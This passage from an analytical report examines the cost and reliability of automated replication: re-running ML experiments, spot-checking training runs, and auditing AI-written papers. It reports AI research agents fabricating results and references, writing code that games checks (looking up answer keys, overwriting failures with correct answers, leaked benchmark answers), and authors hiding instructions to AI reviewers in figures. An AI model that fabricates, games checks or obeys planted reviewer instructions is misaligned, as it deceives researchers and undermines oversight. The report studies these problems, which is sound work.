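Premise 5 is therefore false for a re-run alone, which can miss leaks, missing controls, poor measures and stretched conclusions. It is already partly true for a wider automated check, at least where the data and code are available, and will probably become more so. An editor who wanted to stop checking papers personally would have to commission that wider check and would still have to decide what the paper needed to show.

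## The cost of re-running large experiments

Premise 6 is that editors can afford the checks they commission. They pay for the agent's time (mostly language model fees), the computing the experiment needs, and people to decide what unclear results mean. The agent's time and the computing are now cheap for most machine-learning papers, but for the largest training runs, computing alone costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

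### The price of checking an ordinary paper

Salunkhe and colleagues give the clearest prices at the low end in their accounts for RECLAIM. They charged computing at $2 per hour on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, and capped the budget at 96 hours per paper, so no attempt could use more than $192 of computing. The 396 runs that started cost $4,835 in total, an average of $12.21 each.

| Model | Model fees per run | Computing per run | Total cost per confirmed reproduction |
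|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.15 | $13.51 | $50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.83 | $5.34 | $61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $2.39 | $8.06 | $80 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $7.32 | $11.24 | $80 |
| All four | $2.67 | $9.54 | $66 |

The cost per success, in the last column, is much higher than the cost per run because most runs failed. MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest cost per run but not the lowest cost per success.

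Stronger models would raise the fees. Muse Spark 1.2 read about 15 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run and wrote about 340,000. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, with no discount for text the model has already read, the fees for the same run would be $84, far more than the cost of its computing. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

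The average of $12.21 also understates what a finished replication costs, because many agents never ran the whole experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that running each of the 100 target experiments once would take about 1,154 H100-hours, or $23 per paper. The agents used an average of 472 hours for all 100 papers. The gap was widest for the 12 papers with the largest budget, whose experiments need 32 to 96 hours each. The agents spent only about six hours per attempt on these, so lack of skill limited them rather than lack of money.

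These estimates are rough, since only 20 of the 100 could come directly from the paper. They also cover only the cheapest experiment that supports the main claim. Among the 620 NeurIPS papers eligible for the benchmark, the median estimate for that experiment was even lower than $23, at about four H100-hours, or $8.

Hugging Face warned participants in the ICML challenge that paid access to models or search engines, rather than GPUs, may be the main expense for papers on agents and language-model systems. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded the 15 papers of this kind among the candidates they audited.

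Their total also leaves out the cost of human labour. The researchers checked by hand what had been released with 200 candidate papers, and people then graded every run. At $100 an hour, having an expert spend one hour on each of the 76 runs that did the right experiment but missed the tolerance would cost $7,600, more than all 396 runs together. An hour on every run would cost $39,600. That is still much cheaper than the 13 working days that human teams spent on each economics or political science paper, but human judgement is now the largest expense. It is probably also the largest expense for Gao and Xiao's specification checks, which cost tens of dollars per paper before anyone read the results.

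An organiser can save some of this expert time by buying more computing. If a single training run misses the published number, five runs will often show whether chance could explain the gap. Five runs at $23 each cost $115, about as much as one hour of the expert's time.

### A frontier training run

At the other extreme, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, its flagship model of 2025. This is 2.6 million times the largest budget in RECLAIM and, at about $2 an hour, comes to $490 million. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

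Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's public records, but probably not the largest ever. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the same database up to July 2026 and still puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate the cost of their newest models, and their budgets have grown enormously. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this presumably includes serving customers as well as training.

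Cheap agents would not make repeating a large experiment in full affordable. Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing frontier models to research staff and nearly all the rest to hardware. Even if agents did all of the staff's work for free, more than half of the cost would remain.

A replicator would save more by skipping the original team's exploration. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs' share was 22.6% (roughly $32 million) and 12.3% (roughly $27 million), respectively, for about a year's worth of released models.

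Repeating the final training run would leave most of the research unchecked. A developer chooses its data and the methods it scales up based on exploratory experiments, and a mistake in one of those experiments would carry over into a faithful repeat. Training is also partly random, and the repeat would add only one more result. If the second model scored two points lower than the first, nobody could tell whether the original score was wrong or lucky without paying for a third run.

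Many claims about a frontier model can be checked without retraining it. For example, anyone with access to the model can re-run its benchmarks. Retraining matters for claims about how the model was made, such as which data the developer used or whether a new method caused an improvement. Even for these claims, researchers can get some of the evidence in several ways at a small fraction of the cost of retraining.

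### Smaller versions of the experiment

Authors often report results for smaller models alongside their largest, and the simplest option is to repeat one of those smaller experiments, as RECLAIM does. The replicator can then compare its result with a published number. However, this misses any error confined to the largest model. If the team in the invented study reported a gain for both a small and a large model, and the typo was in the large model's row, an agent that repeated only the small experiment would not find it.

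When even the smallest reported experiment costs too much to re-run, an agent can run a smaller one. There is no published number to match at that size, so the agent can only check whether the effect goes in the same direction. This is risky because effects change with scale.

An agent that tests only a small model can confirm an improvement that doesn't hold for a large one. Suppose the part of a model's prediction error that shrinks with size is 100/*N*^0.35 with the ordinary training method and 80/*N*^0.34 with a new one, where *N* is the number of parameters. At 100 million parameters, this part of the error is 4% lower with the new method. The two methods are equal at about 5 billion parameters, and at 70 billion it is 3% higher with the new method. Measuring the exponents accurately enough to predict this reversal is hard, since they differ by only 0.01.

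Something similar happened in research on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites two later attempts to explain the disagreement. One explanation is that Kaplan's team did not count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers that the model can process. These parameters make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out distorted the trend across sizes.

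A replicator can reduce the risk of being misled by a small test by running the experiment at several sizes. If the advantage shrinks steadily from the smallest to the largest, it may well vanish at full scale. If it holds steady, the small test is better evidence, although the trend could still break outside the range tested. A failed small test doesn't refute the claim, because some effects appear only in large models or late in training. For the ICML challenge, Hugging Face allowed toy or synthetic versions only when the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible, and told participants to label them and explain the obstacle. That seems the right rule, since a reader who sees only "verified" will assume the agent tested the published claim.

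### Re-analysing the Chinchilla data

Sometimes a checker can find an error in an expensive study without training any models. A well-known example is the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used the results to choose the size of a model called Chinchilla. Many developers adopted their advice.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached it by three methods. The third was to fit a formula for a model's loss, or prediction error:

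*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as *N* and *D* grow, respectively.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check the third method but did not have the original data, so they recovered part of it from a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. After excluding five outliers, they had 240 training runs for refitting the formula.

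| | Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (training data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Recommended tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The new fit described the data much better. It also agreed with the first two methods and with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

The published margins of error also looked too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval, based on 240 training runs, was about 50 times wider. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 50² × 240, or 600,000, runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

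One of the original lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early in the repeated fits that produced the margins of error, so the estimates barely varied between fits and looked extremely precise. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the main text added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical training set.

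Rerunning the original fitting code would have reproduced the faulty numbers, because the program would have stopped early again. Retraining all 400 models and running the same code on them would have been very expensive and would probably have repeated the error. Besiroglu and colleagues found the error by writing their own fit and comparing the result with the paper's other methods, which an AI agent could do for a few dollars.

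But a re-analysis takes the recorded losses as given, so if Hoffmann and colleagues had mismeasured them, the new fit would have been based on the same wrong values. Finding an error in one part of a study also doesn't necessarily overturn its conclusion. Here the correction made the third method agree with the main advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* later found that this advice held up under deliberate changes to the analysis.

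### Re-running random segments of a training run

A re-analysis can't show whether a developer trained a model in the way it claims. To check this without repeating the whole run, a verifier can repeat short pieces of it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in 2021 under the name proof of learning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how an outside body could use it to check which data went into a model:

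1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights, a list of the data used since the last checkpoint, and the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights).
2. The verifier picks a checkpoint, loads it, and trains on the listed data up to the next one.
3. If the resulting weights differ too much from the developer's, the verifier rejects the record.

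The developer has to commit to the whole record before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could repair only those. It can commit by publishing a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) arranges the hashes in a tree, so the developer needs to reveal only the data for the segments under test. This matters to companies that treat their data as a trade secret, though they may still be reluctant to hand over checkpoints.

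The chance of catching a problem depends on how many segments are bad, meaning that the listed data and code would not have produced the recorded weights. If a run has *n* segments, *b* of them bad, and the verifier re-runs *k* at random, the chance of picking at least one bad segment is

1 − C(*n* − *b*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* segments out of *n*. The table applies this to a training run that cost $490 million, assuming that the verifier recognises every bad segment it re-runs.

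| Segments in the run | Bad segments | Segments re-run | Chance of catching at least one | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 20% | $98 million |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 90% | $98 million |
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 90% | $441 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 88% | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.2% | $1 million |

Spot checks can catch widespread cheating but often miss a single bad segment. When a tenth of the run is bad, checking 20 segments gives nearly the same chance of detection whether they make up a fifth of the training or a five-hundredth. Shorter segments therefore allow a check with far less computation, but they require more stored checkpoints. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer state, so 10,000 of them would fill 140 petabytes. The verifier also needs a computing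 cluster large enough to train the model, even if only for minutes.

Random checks tend to miss problems like the leak in the invented study, because eighty test questions with their answers would fit into one step of a large training run. A verifier could look for suspicious segments instead. One proposal is to re-run those with the largest changes in the weights, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* points out that no method of this sort has a formal security guarantee.

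*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that needs less compute and checks whether a model was trained on particular data. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can run saved checkpoints on an example and look for a temporary improvement. In the invented study, the verifier could try this with the 500 test questions. The developer also commits to the random seed in advance, which removes one way to construct a false record. In the paper's experiments, these procedures caught every attack known from earlier work on proof of learning.

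Like any re-execution, a segment check repeats any bugs in the training code, so it shows only that the developer carried out the training as described.

### Differences in rounding between machines

Segment checks are complicated because repeating the same training step often doesn't produce exactly the same weights. Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the 32-bit format that many programs use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of the additions can vary between chip models and between runs on the same chip. The differences are tiny at first but grow as each training step builds on the last.

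The verifier therefore has to accept weights that are close to the recorded ones. Tightening the limit on how far they can differ makes it harder for a dishonest developer to hide small changes, but leads to more false accusations. If an honest segment has a 1% chance of falling outside the limit, a check of 20 segments will wrongly reject about 18% of honest training runs. Re-running a failed segment several times reduces these false rejections, as does using shorter segments, which leave less time for differences to grow.

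Another option is to remove the differences. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the trainer compute in higher precision than it needed, round the results at set points, and record the direction of any rounding that was close enough to go either way. A verifier who followed the record got exactly the same weights on a different type of GPU. They tested this on models with up to about 117 million parameters, so whether the method is practical for models thousands of times larger remains to be shown.

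Most replications do not have to reproduce a model's exact weights. Someone checking whether a method raises accuracy needs to know only whether the published gain is larger than the normal variation between runs. That requires training the model repeatedly, which is easy to afford at $23 a run but prohibitively expensive at $490 million.

### Experiments in physical laboratories

Agents that replicate laboratory work need machines to handle the materials. The largest test so far used Eve, a robotic laboratory built to search for drugs. In 2022 Katherine Roper, Ross King and colleagues used software to search 12,260 papers on breast cancer for statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene. They selected 74 statements of medical interest, and two teams used Eve to test them on two lines of breast cancer cells. The tests found significant evidence that 43 of the 74 were repeatable within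 one laboratory under the same conditions. For 22 (30%), they also found significant evidence across different teams or conditions.

The other 52 statements are not necessarily false. A drug may affect a gene in some cells but not in others, or only at a certain dose, and a short statement extracted from a paper often omits such conditions. A robot is no better than an agent at filling in details that the authors left out. Human teams had the same problem in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and in eight years completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the 193 original descriptions was complete enough for the teams to design a replication without asking the authors.

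Roper and colleagues chose claims that a robot could test just by adding liquids to cells on standard plates and measuring the result. Automated laboratories have since done such work on a much larger scale. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory through more than 36,000 reactions in search of a cheaper way to make proteins. A laboratory like this could repeat many published experiments of the same type, but not those that require surgery on mice or a year of patient follow-up. Having an agent plan the experiment also doesn't shorten the time cells need to grow.

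Automated replication can go wrong at interpreting the results, even when the robots work well. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the software had misidentified a known compound with a disordered structure as a new, ordered one. A robotic replicator that used similar software could report a false match for the same reason.

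Re-analysis is often the cheapest check. In 2016, Elisabeth Bik and colleagues checked the images in 20,621 biomedical papers and found suspicious duplications in 3.8% of them, without repeating any experiments.

### When a re-run is worth its price

Whether a check is worth buying depends on what it is likely to prevent. A simple rule is to run it if

chance of an error × chance that the check detects it × harm avoided > cost of the check.

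The cost of re-running large experiments should include the time people spend on flagged results, even those that turn out to be false alarms. Avoided harm counts as a benefit only if someone would act on the finding.

Suppose a company plans to spend $50,000 on training with the invented method, and will waste all of it if the 4-point gain is not real. If there is a 30% chance of an error and a re-run would detect half of such errors, the check saves $7,500 on average. The check costs well under $1,000, even with several training runs and a few hours of an expert's time. If nobody will use the method and an undetected error would waste only $100 of readers' time, the same check saves $15 on average, which is less than the computing for one run costs.

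Repeating a $490 million training run in full is worth the price only if an error would do more than $12 billion of damage, assuming a 5% chance of an error and an 80% chance of detecting it. A segment check that costs $1 million and has an 88% chance of detecting widespread tampering is worth buying if the tampering would do more than about $114 million of damage, even when the chance of tampering is only 1%.

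A check's value depends on its chance of catching the errors that are likely, so re-executing a paper's code is poor value even at a few cents if the main worry is a bug in that code. It makes sense to run the cheapest informative check first, because its result changes the value of the next one. If a result has a 30% chance of being wrong and passes a test that catches 60% of errors and raises no false alarms, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 15%, so a second, more expensive check has only about half as much to find.

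By this rule, premise 6 holds for the central claim of most machine-learning papers that anyone intends to rely on. It fails for full repeats of frontier training runs and for much laboratory work, where verifiers have to use partial checks instead. Those checks depend on records that only the original researchers can keep. A developer that didn't save its checkpoints, data order and random seeds during training can't supply them afterwards, however much a verifier is willing to pay.

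## Routine re-running of AI-generated research

AI agents can now choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper with very little help, sometimes for less than $10. People can't read all of these papers, let alone repeat the experiments, so automated replication is especially attractive here. An agent can save every script, log and output file, and many of its experiments are small, so a re-run is easier (premise 1) and cheaper (premise 6) than it is for human research. But a larger share of the papers may be wrong, which makes a match less convincing (premise 2), and the checker may be the same model that made the mistakes (premise 3).

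### Papers that look better than their files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, measured how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. In their test, ResearchArena, they had Codex (running GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (K2.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6) each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. The agents came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers, following only short guidelines.

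The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that sees only the manuscript, scored the papers on the ICLR conference's scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, about the same as human submissions to ICLR (5.42). All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and result files. The averages fell from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code's papers, from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex's, and from 4.24 to 3.38 for Kimi Code's.

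Part of that drop could come from stricter reviewers rather than from what they saw in the files. The researchers' own inspection, in which two of them went through each paper and its files together, is clearer evidence.

| Agent | Papers whose results don't match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% |

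Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference. They also found that the manuscript-only reviewer judged human work poorly. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, whereas human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02.

A checker can catch this kind of mismatch by comparing the paper with its result files, without running any code. The checker has to run the code when a result file is itself wrong, for example because an agent wrote invented values into it.

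Expert readers also miss invented results. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six research systems the questions behind eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025. The systems are old by current standards, and most ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini. They produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and automated reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37. Three human experts then reviewed each accepted paper, and 59% of their evaluations reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

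Reviewers raised this complaint least often, at a rate of 33%, about CycleResearcher, the only one of the systems that writes papers without running any experiments. Any experimental results in its papers had to be invented, and anyone who had asked for its code would have found this out immediately. The sample is very small, however, and two of the eight source papers are position papers, which may not need experiments.

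EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that a December study found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. Only three of the nine agents tested produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

A match leaves more doubt when most results are wrong. Suppose that only 30% of results are right and that the replicator matches 93% of these. If it also matches 5% of the wrong results, a match raises the probability that a result is right to 89%. If the replicator shares many of the author's errors and matches 40% of the wrong results, a match raises the probability only to 50%.

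### The Society of AI Scientists

The largest trial of agents checking each other's research is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. Other agents could check the studies by running code. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so an author and its checker often had the same blind spots.

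People chose the topics, set the budgets and provided the hardware. The rules left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Such a ledger guards against the mismatches that were common in ResearchArena. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the papers reported their outputs faithfully, but the outputs could still be wrong.

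In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each paper. 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, less than four cents each. When the referees' credit ran out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each. In the first, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the second, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

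After the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Re-executing the code would probably have missed all four faults. The agents found them by reading the code, and in the last case they measured the fault's effect by running a corrected version. A useful routine check therefore has to include both reading and running the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes such a system for agent-written papers, called ReAgent, which first looks in the repository for the code behind each claim, then runs the code to collect further evidence.

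The text-only referees were much less useful on their own. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The editor remarked that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all drafts are broken, an objection from such a referee raises the probability that a draft is broken from 50% to only 52%.

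Referees' objections became more valuable when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 objections that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees can therefore suggest good tests even if they can't predict the results. Testing only the major objections would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion.

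Maier identifies interpretation as the agents' weakest point. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. That inference is often wrong because a small study can easily miss a real effect. A re-run would reproduce the null result without correcting the mistake. Agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. These errors occur when a program sends a service too many requests, so a replicator working under the same limit could have got the same result.

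The study also compared 202 agent papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, for experimental rigour and for matching claims to evidence. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured replication pipeline. That suggests routine replication improves research, although the laboratories may have differed in other ways. The ratings are also doubtful evidence, because the judges read only the text. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a simple check using text with scrambled words.

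Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance. On continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, 20% of their core studies introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of the human conference papers. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built. A re-run can confirm such a diagnosis, but someone has to decide whether the problem matters outside that setup.

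### Five designs for routine checks

Several organisations now run or propose routine checks, which differ mainly in how independent the checker is and who makes the final decision.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Google Cloud that audits its own papers. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) presents AuditOwl, an agent that examines other people's code. Torres describes MoltJournal, a preprint server where AI agents submit, review and revise papers. NeurIPS 2026 has an official track for reproducibility studies, organised by the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). STAI-X 2026, the conference where Dong and colleagues tested their agent, required papers to pass the audit to be published.

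| Design | Who checks | When | What they check | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo | The developers' own agents | Before release | The paper and its complete code | The developers |
| AuditOwl | An outside agent | Before or after submission | The paper and its released code | Authors or reviewers who read the findings |
| MoltJournal | Agents from different model families, where possible | On submission | The submission | Rules enforced by software, and an editor who judges the reviews |
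| NeurIPS 2026 track | Researchers who choose to study a published paper | After publication | Whatever is public, plus new experiments | Reviewers and readers |
| STAI-X 2026 | The conference's agent | After acceptance, before publication | Code, data and the authors' checklist | Human reviewers |

### How independent is the checker?

ScientistTwo has the most complete materials and the least independent checker. It tries to improve on published machine-learning methods and produced papers on 86 of the 107 problems it attempted. The audit re-runs the code and compares the scores, looks for violations of the task's rules, confirms that every reference exists, and checks that the paper's description of the method matches the code.

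On the project's website, Nam and colleagues say that "every paper" is re-examined and that the results are "fully verified and reproducible". The audit results in their paper cover 49 of the 86 papers. All 49 passed all four checks, but other agents had already corrected the papers on three of those four points. Without those corrections, the description matched the code in 39 of 50 papers, and 19 of 1,840 references did not exist. The corrections relied partly on the coding agent that had written the programs.

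Correcting a paper before release helps its readers, but the perfect score then shows only that the system can pass its own test. It doesn't show how many faults an outsider would find. The correction can also hide a mistake, because rewriting the description to match buggy code makes the bug part of the stated method.

When the auditor re-ran the code for the 50 papers in the uncorrected version, all of their scores reproduced, including those of one paper whose code gamed the task's rules. Only the separate search for rule violations caught the gaming.

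The audit comes from an earlier Google system, where people played a larger part in it. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents it as an automated protocol for evaluating AI-generated papers. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the developers applied it to 15 papers from each of five systems, and human reviewers verified every problem it flagged in three of the four checks. They could test the scores of 12 papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, and only five scores reproduced. Some failures had an innocent explanation. In two cases, the code tuned itself only when an environment variable had a particular value, and the re-run used a different value. Someone had to read the code to distinguish this from an invented score.

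AuditOwl is more independent, because the people who run it did not write the papers it checks. Iversen and colleagues applied it to 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had already passed human peer review. The agent compares each paper's claims with the code, and a second pass then tries to refute its findings. It could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. In those, it reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity.

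Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of these findings and considered two incorrect (1.7%) and another ten trivial. If the rest are similar, about ten of the 609 are wrong. That false-alarm rate is low, and readers can check the findings quickly because each one points to specific places in the paper and the code. But the researchers judged only what AuditOwl had reported, so the trial doesn't show how many discrepancies it missed. A real discrepancy also doesn't mean that the paper's conclusion is wrong. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the paper's description and what the code does.

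The audit also shows that few of these papers could be fully re-run. Only 8% had code that AuditOwl could locate for every result it tried to trace. A research agent that saves its whole workspace could do much better, which would make AI-written work easier to check.

MoltJournal, an experiment by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, draws its review panels from different model families where possible to make the reviewers independent of one another. Agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor considers adequate. The journal has no editor-in-chief, and every submission, review and decision goes into a public log. Mixing model families may reduce shared errors, though the benefit was unclear among leading models. It can't make up for failing to examine the code, as the Society's text-only referees showed. The credit system gives agents a reason to write enough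 reviews, but the quality of those reviews depends on the editor's standard.

The NeurIPS track relies on researchers rather than a standing process. It accepted 16 papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December 2026. Sixteen studies can't cover a field in which one conference receives almost 20,000 submissions a year, but they can go deeper than a routine check because the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge also invites tests of whether findings generalise. Studies like these could also help calibrate automated checkers, if the checkers assessed the same original papers without seeing the studies' results.

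### Re-runs as a condition of publication

At STAI-X, a paper with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings. Authors first filled in a checklist that gave, for each figure or table, the command to produce it, the data needed, the expected running time and how closely the numbers should agree. One agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each result, and a second agent reviewed its findings. People approved every request before it went to the authors.

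The threat of exclusion seems to have worked. The conference raised 20 issues across ten papers, and all ten teams updated their code. All 20 issues were eventually closed, but in six cases the agent recommended closing the issue because the missing code had arrived, without reproducing the result in full. For 68 of the 133 results, a full check would have exceeded the available time or computing. The condition was therefore closer to releasing working materials than to reproducing the results.

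People also overruled the agent. After the authors had responded, it recommended keeping five issues open. In one, it had reported a missing calculation, which a reviewer found elsewhere in the code. In another, the reviewer accepted a figure drawn from the authors' saved timings, although nobody had measured all of the timings again. Someone would have had to make this second decision even if the agent had been more accurate, because it depends on what the conference wants its condition to guarantee.

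The checklist unexpectedly limited what the agent checked in one paper. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers three times with the authors' answers and three times without them. The agent asked for changes in 58% of its assessments with the answers and 72% without them. Many of the requests it dropped were probably unnecessary, because the authors had explained the limitation. But in that one paper, the agent followed the checklist's instruction to build a table from saved results, and in all three runs it went no further back than those results. In one of the runs without the checklist, it traced the data further back and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

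An agent would fill in the checklist for AI-written papers. It could describe its work more completely than most people describe theirs, but if it had misunderstood the experiment, its answers would direct the checker away from the mistake. A conference could reduce this risk by running one check with the author's instructions and another without them.

A re-run at the end also can't reveal the experiments that an agent ran and discarded. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses a proposal for a central repository where AI systems would register their hypotheses in advance. The repository would have to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could write its hypotheses after seeing the results.

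### Checks inside AI laboratories

A company that uses its own agents' findings has a stronger reason than a journal to re-run the experiments, because it will spend money based on the results. It also has the saved models and complete logs, which outsiders usually lack. It could require an independent re-run before an AI-generated result influences a large training run.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) builds similar conditions into the software that research agents use. An agent can't start a run under a plan until the plan is frozen, and can't finalise a manuscript until a reviewer has accepted it. One component produces the evidence and another judges it, which prevents an agent from approving its own work. If both components use the same model, however, the second may still repeat the first one's misunderstanding.

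The leading companies' statements about their own practice mostly concern programming. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check or had low stakes, and kept many design decisions for themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its coding agent, Codex, automatically reviewed almost every change its engineers proposed. Both statements are over a year old, and agents have improved greatly since. Both describe a division of labour in which people decide what to delegate by how easy it is to check. That becomes risky if people treat a successful re-run as proof that an experiment was easy to check.

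### The case for machine-only checking

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott argue that AI could produce evidence on public policy faster and more cheaply than people ever have, and that the checking must also be automated because nobody can check thousands of papers by hand.

A human reproduction team in economics or political science spends about 13 working days on a paper. At that rate, checking the Society's 936 studies as they appeared would have needed about 200 people working full-time for the twelve weeks. Meanwhile, automated checking is quickly getting cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the lowest price of catching half of the errors in their benchmark fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

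Accuracy is also improving. The best checker caught 99% of errors in papers with one planted error each, and AuditOwl's findings were almost always correct. Human reviewers had passed every paper in which AuditOwl found a discrepancy. Requiring people to approve each verdict could delay the process, and they might sometimes replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

One problem with this argument is that it combines results from different systems. The 99% is the share of known kinds of error that one checker caught, while the 1.7% is the share of another checker's findings that were wrong. No single system has shown both results on the same AI-written papers. A benchmark also covers only the errors its designers thought to include, so it is unlikely to include an error that every model overlooks unless a person noticed it first.

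Authors will adapt to the checker too. Torres cites cases of authors hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their figures. A check that runs the code is harder to influence this way than one that reads the text, but an agent that reads a repository can find hidden instructions there too. Research agents might also learn to satisfy an automated check, without any intention to deceive, if their developers reward them for passing it.

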